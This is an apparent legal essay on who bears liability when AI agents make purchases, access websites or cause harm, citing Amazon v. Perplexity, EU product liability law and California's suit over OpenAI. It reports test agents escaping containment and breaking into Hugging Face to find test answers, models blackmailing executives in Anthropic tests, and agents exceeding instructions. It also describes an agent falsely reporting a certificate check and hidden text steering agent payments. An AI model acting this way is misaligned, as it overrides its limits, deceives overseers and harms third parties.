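That view has a less convenient consequence for mistakes. Agency law treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the facts matter to the agent's duties. If a human buyer working for the manufacturer noticed that a quote of 4 cents was a typing error, the manufacturer would count as knowing it too. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI agents could "simplify litigation", because nobody would have to work out what the people behind an opaque system knew. Mik warns that a deployer might then count as knowing everything its agent had processed or could have inferred, and that "knowledge" spread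 across the weights of a neural network is hard to extract. A court that treats the agent as a tool avoids that problem but can't apply the rule. If the agent recorded that the price looked wrong, the court would treat the note as a document in the manufacturer's files that no employee had read.

### Who pays the extra $10,000

On the instrument view, the manufacturer placed the $60,000 order itself. Its $50,000 limit was a private plan, so a supplier that never saw it can demand the full price. The manufacturer pays $10,000 over its limit but also receives 2,500 extra parts, so its loss is $10,000 minus whatever those parts are worth to it.

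Apparent authority usually leads to the same result, but the supplier has more to prove. It has to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to place an order of this size, and that the belief came from something the manufacturer did. Three earlier orders of about $60,000 from the same agent, all paid without complaint, would probably be enough. A first order is harder because the supplier has no such history to rely on. The manufacturer has published an Agent Card in its own name and connected the agent to a company account, and the supplier would have to argue that this is like appointing someone purchasing manager.

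DeMott thinks that apparent authority could give courts "anchor points for liability" when a company presents a tool to outsiders as if it were an agent. Mik disagrees. The doctrine assumes that the outsider sees two parties, an agent and its principal, but a customer on a shopping site probably sees one company and its website. The problem is worse when the outsider also uses software, because nobody at the supplier believed anything about anyone's authority when the order went through. If a court required that belief and couldn't find it, the supplier, which might already have cut the metal, would have no contract and no human manager to sue for claiming authority.

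Mik answers that courts don't need apparent authority here, because the user of a tool is liable without it. That seems right for the parts order. The instrument view gives a predictable answer without making courts search for beliefs that no one held, and it puts the loss on the company that chose where to keep the limit.

The result changes if the supplier's software could read the limit, as it could in an AP2 mandate. If the supplier has a signed file that caps the agent's spending at $50,000, it can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $60,000. On the instrument view, because of the same file, the manufacturer never appeared to agree to the higher price. Either way, the supplier has no contract for the $60,000 order and bears its own loss, unless the manufacturer learns what happened and uses all 15,000 parts anyway.

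A manufacturer that has to pay will want to recover the money. It could have sued a manager who disobeyed the limit, but here the obvious defendant is the developer whose software exceeded it. That claim depends first on the manufacturer's contract with the developer, which the developer probably wrote.

### Control, and who has it

Agency law can still be a useful guide to the problems that AI agents cause, even if they aren't legal agents. Kolt uses it this way, alongside the economics of delegation. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform it likes, when it has to report back, or whether it can pass work to other agents. Principals have always had these problems with human agents, who know things their principals don't, exercise discretion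 and may have other loyalties. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts they will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match.

DeMott warns that borrowing selectively from agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology" from the rules that give it meaning. Kolt mainly wants to use agency law to guide the design and regulation of AI agents, so their positions differ less than they seem to. They would conflict if a court applied the rules on employers' liability for employees to AI agents by analogy.

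Those rules depend on control. A company that supervises its AI agent closely would look like an employer, and one that gives an agent a budget and leaves it unsupervised would look more like the customer of an independent contractor. Kolt warns that liability based on control rewards owners who don't control their agents. Exempting the customer makes some sense with human contractors, because the injured person can sue the contractor. With an AI agent, the exemption would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. The instrument view avoids this problem in contract, where an order placed through a tool is still the owner's even if the owner doesn't supervise the tool. It helps less in tort, because a person who uses a tool is normally liable only for using it carelessly.

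The deployer may not have most of the control in any case. Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer still influences an agent after the user has put it to work, but agency law has no category for a hidden second principal, so courts have no clear basis for imposing duties on one. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer uses hidden instructions to make it favour shops that share revenue with the developer. A human agent who took secret commissions from suppliers when buying for someone would breach the duty of loyalty. Lee proposes reworking that duty to account for the developer.

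Deven Desai and Mark Riedl would rely more on engineering. They argue that the technical links between developers and their agents already constrain the software, arguably more tightly than law disciplines human agents. They want developers to use the law's idea of loyalty when deciding whose interests an agent should serve, and to build agents that explain their plans before acting and their behaviour afterwards. If the agent had announced "15,000 parts, $60,000", the manufacturer would have had a chance to stop it. But someone has to read the announcement, which removes some of the benefit of an unattended agent. Lee's concern also still applies, because a developer that earns commission has little reason to build an agent that reveals the commission.

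Lawmakers and regulators appear to be moving towards documented limits on what agents may do. The Regulatory Review describes a bill by US Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, that would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and to have authorisation that states what they may do and that the user can revoke. Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) advises companies to build authority limits, human oversight and logs into their agents from the start.

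One American court has applied agency law to a developer, though as an agent instead of a principal. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday for discrimination. He said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring software and that every employer had turned him down. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed, because the federal discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents and the employers had allegedly handed Workday the task of rejecting candidates. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants itself.

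The legal agent in *Mobley v. Workday* was the company, which is a legal person and can pay, and it did the job through its software. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim in a collective action, and in July extended the action to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated. But they offer a way to hold a developer liable without making its program a person, at least where a statute covers agents and the deployer has delegated a real decision.

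### Amazon v. Perplexity

A developer can also argue that an AI agent's acts belong entirely to the user. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted that argument in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on how the main American anti-hacking statute applies to AI agents.

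Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to find.
2. The browser fetches a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back an instruction, which the Assistant carries out on the page.

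Perplexity's servers determine the Assistant's steps but never contact Amazon's servers. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a passage in which the court noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. As SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains, much of the dispute was about Perplexity's refusal to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have identified when an AI agent was active and allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. In November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked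 by the Platform* (2026), Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user.

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably succeed. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which a company that had users' permission to enter Facebook also needed Facebook's permission. She barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The appeals court paused the order eight days later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

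The appeal judges struggled to find a comparison, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The three judges rejected the comparison with a key. To "access" a computer under the CFAA means to enter it, and Perplexity's servers had not communicated with Amazon's. Perplexity had not entered by using the Assistant as its tool either, because the user entered, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant couldn't be the intruder because the statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person. The court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The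 claim under California's statute failed for the same reason, even though that statute defines access more broadly.

Amazon fairly replied that servers that determine where to click play an active part. The judges answered that the servers did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. They were also interpreting a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguity in such statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were a hacker, its customers might be guilty of helping it. That concern explains much of the result, and it would matter much less in an ordinary claim for damages.

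The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon complained, among other things, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought users would blame the Assistant for that. They lifted the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court.

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. According to Wilson Sonsini, claims such as interference with property or with contracts remain possible. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the ruling only assessed Amazon's chances on the evidence so far, and that the answer could change for an agent with more autonomy, a developer with more control, or servers that contact the website directly.

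Many agents already work in that last way. Wu points to OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses its own virtual computer. It would be odd if the same purchase for the same customer became hacking because the browser ran in a data centre, so Wu proposes that courts consider whom the agent was acting for. An agent carrying out the user's task would have the user's right to enter, unless the website could show that the developer had used the visit for its own purposes. This is a better test than the browser's location, but it doesn't fit Lee's cases neatly. A shopping agent acts for both its user and its developer when it buys the shoes the user wanted from the shop that pays the developer.

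The ruling is awkward for users, because if the user is the one who enters Amazon's site, the user also breaks Amazon's rules by bringing an AI agent. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, wonders how exposed this leaves Perplexity's customers, although Wu finds nothing in the record suggesting that Amazon has closed any of their accounts. A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) cites the data company hiQ, which won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over copying public profiles, then lost on LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

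Amazon has since taken that route, after first asking the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice telling customers that an unauthorised AI agent breaches the conditions they agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rest on contract law, not hacking law. The manufacturer may therefore break a contract by sending a buying agent to a supplier's website, even before the agent buys anything, if the site's terms ban AI agents.

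### Payments that nobody intended

A buyer stuck with an unwanted purchase might try to get the money back from its bank. Payment law protects people against transfers they didn't authorise, but it was written with thieves in mind.

In the United States, Regulation E treats an electronic transfer from a consumer's bank account as unauthorised if someone else starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. Later reporting can raise that to $500, and a consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days may face unlimited liability for later losses.

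If a consumer tells an AI agent to buy one concert ticket for up to $100, it might instead buy three for $300 from the consumer's bank account. On the instrument view, the consumer started the transfer, so it doesn't meet Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer. The consumer could argue that the developer is a separate person who made the payment on its servers. But the definition also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that permission has ended. The tickets may also count as a benefit to the consumer, which would exclude the transfer too. The consumer will probably have to seek a refund from the seller or the developer, since the bank would owe nothing.

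If a thief steals the agent's login details and empties the account, the case is much closer to the one Regulation E was written for, and the consumer should get its protection. If hidden text on a web page causes the agent to pay a thief, the case falls somewhere between the two. It resembles a break-in, because a stranger has taken over the means of payment, but it also resembles a scam in which the victim is tricked into sending the money personally, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover.

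For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but its definition of unauthorised use excludes use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority. So the doctrine that Mik thinks unnecessary for contracts could still decide a card dispute. A cardholder who has let an agent shop at the same store for months may have given it apparent authority to make a purchase there that the cardholder didn't actually authorise.

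Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them. The customer bears at most 50 euros of the loss, or all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank's record that someone used the card correctly is not necessarily enough to prove consent. These rules give the ticket buyer a better argument than in the United States. If the signed mandate set a limit of 100 euros, the buyer never consented to 300 in the agreed form. But if the buyer gave the limit only in a chat with the agent, and the bank had agreed to accept the agent's approval, the bank can argue that it received consent.

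The directive also has a refund rule that suits agents fairly well, though its drafters were thinking of cases like hotel and car hire bills. When the seller starts a payment that the payer approved without an exact amount, the payer has eight weeks to reclaim the money if the sum was more than they could reasonably have expected. Whether a purchase by an AI agent counts as a payment the seller started depends on how the payment companies set it up.

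These rules give the manufacturer little protection. Regulation E covers only consumers, and a European business can sign away several of the directive's protections, including the 50 euro cap. For American business transfers, the Uniform Commercial Code generally lets a bank charge the customer for an order that passed a commercially reasonable security check, if the bank acted in good faith. An order from the company's agent, using the company's credentials, would pass that check. The $5,000 in stablecoins sent to the freight agent came from a wallet the manufacturer controlled, so there is no bank to ask for a refund.

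## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm

A buyer and a seller can agree in advance who bears a loss, and a bank's customer at least has a contract with the bank. A visitor injured at the manufacturer's factory when one of the new parts snaps has no contract with any of them and has to claim in tort, where American law offers four main grounds.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | The difficulty with an AI agent |
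|---|---|---|
| Intentional wrong, such as fraud or trespass | The defendant wanted the result or knew it was practically certain | Often no person wanted it or knew |
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | What counts as reasonable care, and whether more of it would have helped |
| Product liability | A business supplied a defective product, and the defect caused the injury | Whether software is a product, and what a defect in it looks like |
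| Strict liability | The defendant carried on an unusually dangerous activity, and its typical danger caused the harm | Courts apply this to things like blasting, and running AI agents isn't on the list |

Product liability is strict mainly for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its own design and the seller pays regardless of care. To show a design defect, the claimant usually has to point to a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used, which is close to proving negligence. Claims over missing warnings work in much the same way. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. Florida's attorney general has pleaded negligence, strict liability and public nuisance in a suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

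### Wrongs that need an intention

If the supplier's sales agent falsely tells the manufacturer's agent that a weak steel meets the specification, this probably isn't fraud. Fraud requires someone who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The supplier's staff never saw the statement, and the software has nothing that a court recognises as knowledge. The manufacturer can still sue for breach of contract, but without fraud it loses advantages such as punitive damages and a way to avoid any clause that caps the supplier's liability.

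Ayres and Balkin call AI programs "risky agents without intentions" and place responsibility on the people and companies that design and use them. Courts have long presumed that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, which is a precedent for ascribing intentions to a program. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company shouldn't owe less care because it has replaced a human with an AI agent, whether a court ascribes an intention to the program or applies a reasonableness standard.

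That principle is attractive but hard to apply to wrongs that depend on blame. Punitive damages and prison sentences are for people who meant to do harm, and a presumed intention is a weak basis for either. A reasonableness standard avoids this problem by treating the intentional wrong as something like negligence, which carries smaller remedies. But a judge can't substitute that standard in a statute that Congress limited to intentional acts.

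### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Negligence doesn't require anyone to have predicted the particular accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The lamp exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns are an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, so the boy won. The claimants in the 1961 *Wagon Mound* case lost. A ship had spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour, and the oil later caught fire and burned a wharf. The defendants could have foreseen that the oil would cause fouling, but the court accepted that they could not have known it would burn on water.

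Blycha and colleagues apply this rule to AI agents. Developers have published reports of many incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. A deployer therefore knows, or ought to know, that its agent may do something similar, and can't use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse, because that unpredictability is part of the risk it took.

The foreseeability argument is persuasive as long as the court describes the kind of harm fairly narrowly. A deployer can foresee that a buying agent may order unsuitable parts, and can take precautions such as checking certificates. A deployer can also foresee that an AI agent may do something harmful, but that description covers everything and gives no guidance on what to do. The hard cases fall between these two. In 2023, a court might have called it far-fetched that a buying agent would threaten to publish a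 supplier's private emails unless it got a discount. That would be harder to say now, because in 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models blackmailed fictional executives. Each such report widens what deployers ought to foresee, which also gives developers a reason not to publish.

### Targeted changes or strict liability

Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven in Belgium thinks tort law can handle most harm caused by AI agents. In an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, he criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. He argues that AI raises distinctive liability problems only when a system is complex or benefits third parties. Third-party benefits presumably matter because a developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may supply too little AI.

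Herbosch would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. If a developer trained its model on tables that mislabelled steel grades, an injured person wouldn't have to show that the developer had been careless. But the injured person would still have to find the bad tables among trillions of words, and an agent can also make serious errors that aren't caused by bad data.

He also compares the problem of causation to medical malpractice, where a patient may have died even with proper treatment and the court relies on experts for what would probably have happened. Causation may be easier to estimate with software, because an expert can run the same agent many times, which is impossible with a patient's treatment. Say an agent accepts the weak steel in 80 of 1,000 trial runs without a certificate check and in 20 of 1,000 with one. If the check never causes errors, it would have prevented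 60 of every 80, so there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented this one. Civil courts usually require more than 50%. The method works only if someone has kept the model version and instructions the agent was using at the time.

The case for strict liability rests on accidents that happen even when everyone has been careful. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. Suppose a manufacturer's AI buying agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million accident, and a $5,000 certificate check would cut that to 1%. The check prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so the manufacturer is negligent if it skips it. If the manufacturer pays for the check, it is not liable for negligence, and victims bear the remaining $10,000 a year in expected harm.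 If the agent saves the manufacturer only $8,000 a year after the cost of the check, and a human buyer would never have caused such an accident, then using the agent does more harm than good. The manufacturer still has no reason to stop using it, because it pays for none of the harm. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence affects how carefully people do something, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do.

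Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, uses similar reasoning to argue that courts should treat developing the most capable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove what a laboratory should have done differently, which is hard for them to know. It would also remove the advantage that Kolt saw for owners who leave their agents unsupervised.

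Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for deployers as an open question and warn that companies may avoid AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove causation, and a firm too poor to pay a negligence award can't pay a strict liability award either. For commercial accidents like the broken part, Herbosch's modest approach seems enough, since the seller of a defective part is already liable without anyone examining its software. The argument for strict liability is much stronger for agents that can break into other people's computers, because the victims have no dealings with the developer and can't see what precautions it took.

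### What the new statutes change

The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985 and updated it in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, whether the software comes on a device or runs in the cloud, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand is a manufacturer and can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

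A court judges whether an agent is defective by the safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product left its control. It can't use that defence if the defect came from an update it supplied or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in three ways:

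- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

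The directive protects only human beings, and only against death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. It doesn't cover lost money. It would therefore help the factory visitor a lot, but not a manufacturer whose agent overpaid. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the resulting losses themselves.

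The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about bringing it back. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act works mainly through duties and fines, parts of it aren't yet in force, and it doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation. For now, a European who blames a careless deployer has to rely on national negligence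 law.

California's statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) lists the statute among four legal frameworks likely to decide cases of harm by AI agents.

AB 316 stops defendants in California from arguing that the AI agent was responsible for the harm instead of them, but it doesn't create a new claim. The claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant may still offer evidence that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen that the agent would cause it, or shared the fault with others. The practical effect may be small, since courts were already unlikely to accept the argument that AB 316 rules out, as Air Canada found.

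### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Without any human at OpenAI deciding to attack anybody, the agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test and accessed five customer datasets.

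The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the obvious law to use against a hacker, but it requires intentional access. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that lawyers generally think the act probably doesn't apply, partly for that reason. The usual counterexample is Robert Morris, who was convicted over a worm that disabled much of the early internet in 1988, even though he hadn't meant to cause the damage. But he did mean the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its models to attack targets inside its own test.

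The ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* makes attribution easier but doesn't supply the missing intention. The judges there attributed the agent's actions to the user rather than the developer, but the Hugging Face incident involved no outside user. OpenAI had built the models, set the task and run the agents, so the actions can be attributed to OpenAI, and only the intention is missing. If 700 human testers employed by OpenAI had pursued their assigned task into another company's servers, OpenAI might well have been liable as their employer, whatever its managers intended. Ayres and Balkin's principle would put Hugging Face in the same position when the testers are software, but current agency law doesn't, because a program can't be an employee.

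Product liability doesn't help either, because OpenAI hadn't sold the experimental models, and the European directive covers only human victims and only products that someone has placed on the market or put into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a European debate that includes harm during testing, which the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants any new liability act to cover. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

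Negligence looks like the best ground for a claim. The test existed to find out how good the models were at breaking in, so a break-in seems a foreseeable kind of harm. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, which may be true of its details. A court would compare the precautions with the danger of a break-in. Hugging Face would have difficulty recovering its losses, because courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial harm. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused them to businesses that lost trade because of a nearby gas leak. Hugging Face could answer that the agents interfered with its own servers, which is more direct than losing customers because of somebody else's accident.

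A court could impose strict liability only if it found such testing abnormally dangerous, meaning that a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Arguing that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack therefore supports a negligence claim but weakens a strict liability claim.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He chose two claims that don't depend on anyone having meant to break in: public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. Fifteen states led by Iowa had demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding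 Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Their letter, which City & State PA (2026) quotes, also pointed to consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and describes the attack as OpenAI's own. It alleges that:

- the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight;
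- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later;
- OpenAI misled its customers and the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored;
- OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By Xinhua's account of the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

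The allegation that OpenAI knew the risk is important for the nuisance claim. In a lead paint case, a California appeals court held companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta could cite OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered attacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence of that knowledge. OpenAI can reply that it was testing the models to measure the risk, which is very different from promoting a hazard to customers.

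OpenAI's public response is that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesman who says the company has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that OpenAI has engaged constructively. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports Bonta's complaint that the company answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. The case has just begun, and no court has tested these allegations.

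The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, repay any money it obtained improperly, and surrender profits. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement. The penalties would go to the state, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its losses from the intrusion.

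### Four companies and one broken part

OpenAI played every role in its own test, but in ordinary commerce several companies share those roles. As the parts order shows, this quickly makes it harder to decide who pays.

An agent vendor built the manufacturer's buying agent on a model from a separate developer. The manufacturer is the deployer, and the supplier is the counterparty's deployer. The supplier's sales agent confirmed that the parts were made of the steel grade ordered, but attached a certificate showing a weaker grade. The buying agent reported checking the certificate but had never opened the file. The manufacturer fitted one of the parts to a press without inspecting it. The part snapped, injured the visitor and destroyed the press. The visitor's losses are $800,000, and the press was worth $200,000.

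The visitor's easiest claim is against the supplier, which sold a part too weak for the use it was sold for and is liable for that whether a person or a program wrote the sales message. The visitor can also sue the manufacturer for fitting the part without inspecting it, the vendor for a product that doesn't verify certificates, and the developer for a model that reports checks it hasn't made. A jury might, for example, blame the supplier for 50% of the harm, the manufacturer for 30%, the vendor for 15% and the developer for 5%.

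| Party | Share of the $800,000 | If the supplier can't pay | If the supplier pays and the indemnities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Manufacturer | $240,000 | $480,000 | $400,000 |
| Agent vendor | $120,000 | $240,000 | $0 |
| Model developer | $40,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

The third column assumes joint and several liability, under which the visitor can collect the whole sum from any of the four, and those who can pay split the share of any who can't in proportion to their fault. The European directive applies this rule to liable manufacturers. Many American states instead limit each defendant to its own share, so the visitor would lose $400,000 if the supplier had no money. California applies that limit to damages for pain and suffering but not to those for medical bills and lost earnings.

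The last column shows the effect of the contracts. The vendor's standard terms make the manufacturer indemnify it against claims by outsiders, meaning that the manufacturer must cover what the vendor has to pay. The vendor has given the developer a similar promise and passes that cost on to the manufacturer. As a result, the manufacturer pays half the damages although it was only 30% to blame. If the supplier also failed, the manufacturer would owe the full $800,000. The contracts don't bind the visitor, who can still sue the vendor directly. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS reports, courts may also scrutinise such terms when the party disclaiming responsibility designed or controlled the agent. If the terms hold, the vendor and the developer pay nothing, even though they were the companies best able to stop the agent from inventing checks.

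The press belongs to the manufacturer, so the directive doesn't cover it. The manufacturer can claim the $200,000 from the supplier under the sales contract, subject to any limits in that contract. Its claim against the vendor may be capped, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a vendor charging $30,000 a year would pay at most about $30,000.

These shares all depend on proof of what went wrong. The A2A history and the signed files should show what the two agents sent each other, including the certificate, but they won't show why the buying agent failed to open it. The vendor may say that the manufacturer had turned off document checks to save money. The developer may say that the vendor's hidden instructions made the model put speed first. The manufacturer has the settings and logs, the vendor has the instructions, and the developer has the model, which it may have replaced by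 the time anyone sues. Without the original version of the model, an expert can't run the trials that would show whether a better check would have caught the error, so the 5% share is probably the first to disappear.

In an American lawsuit, the visitor can demand any of these records that still exist from all four companies. The European directive's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence would help the visitor against the vendor and the developer, but not against the factory owner, which only used the agent. Under national law, the visitor would have to prove that the owner was careless, without the presumption that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have supplied.

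## What the law on trading and pricing algorithms already requires

Programs have traded with other programs on stock exchanges for decades, so financial regulators faced these problems of proof long before language models existed. They made one licensed firm responsible for each order that reaches an exchange and required that firm to check the order before sending it. They did this rather than wait for courts to divide the blame among everyone who had written, rented or run a faulty program. The best-known failure under these rules was caused by old code on a server and didn't involve AI.

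### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that nobody wanted. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later reconstructed the events. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), they began nine years earlier:

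1. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this too, and a counter told it to stop once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere and never retested Power Peg without it.
2. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
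3. In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
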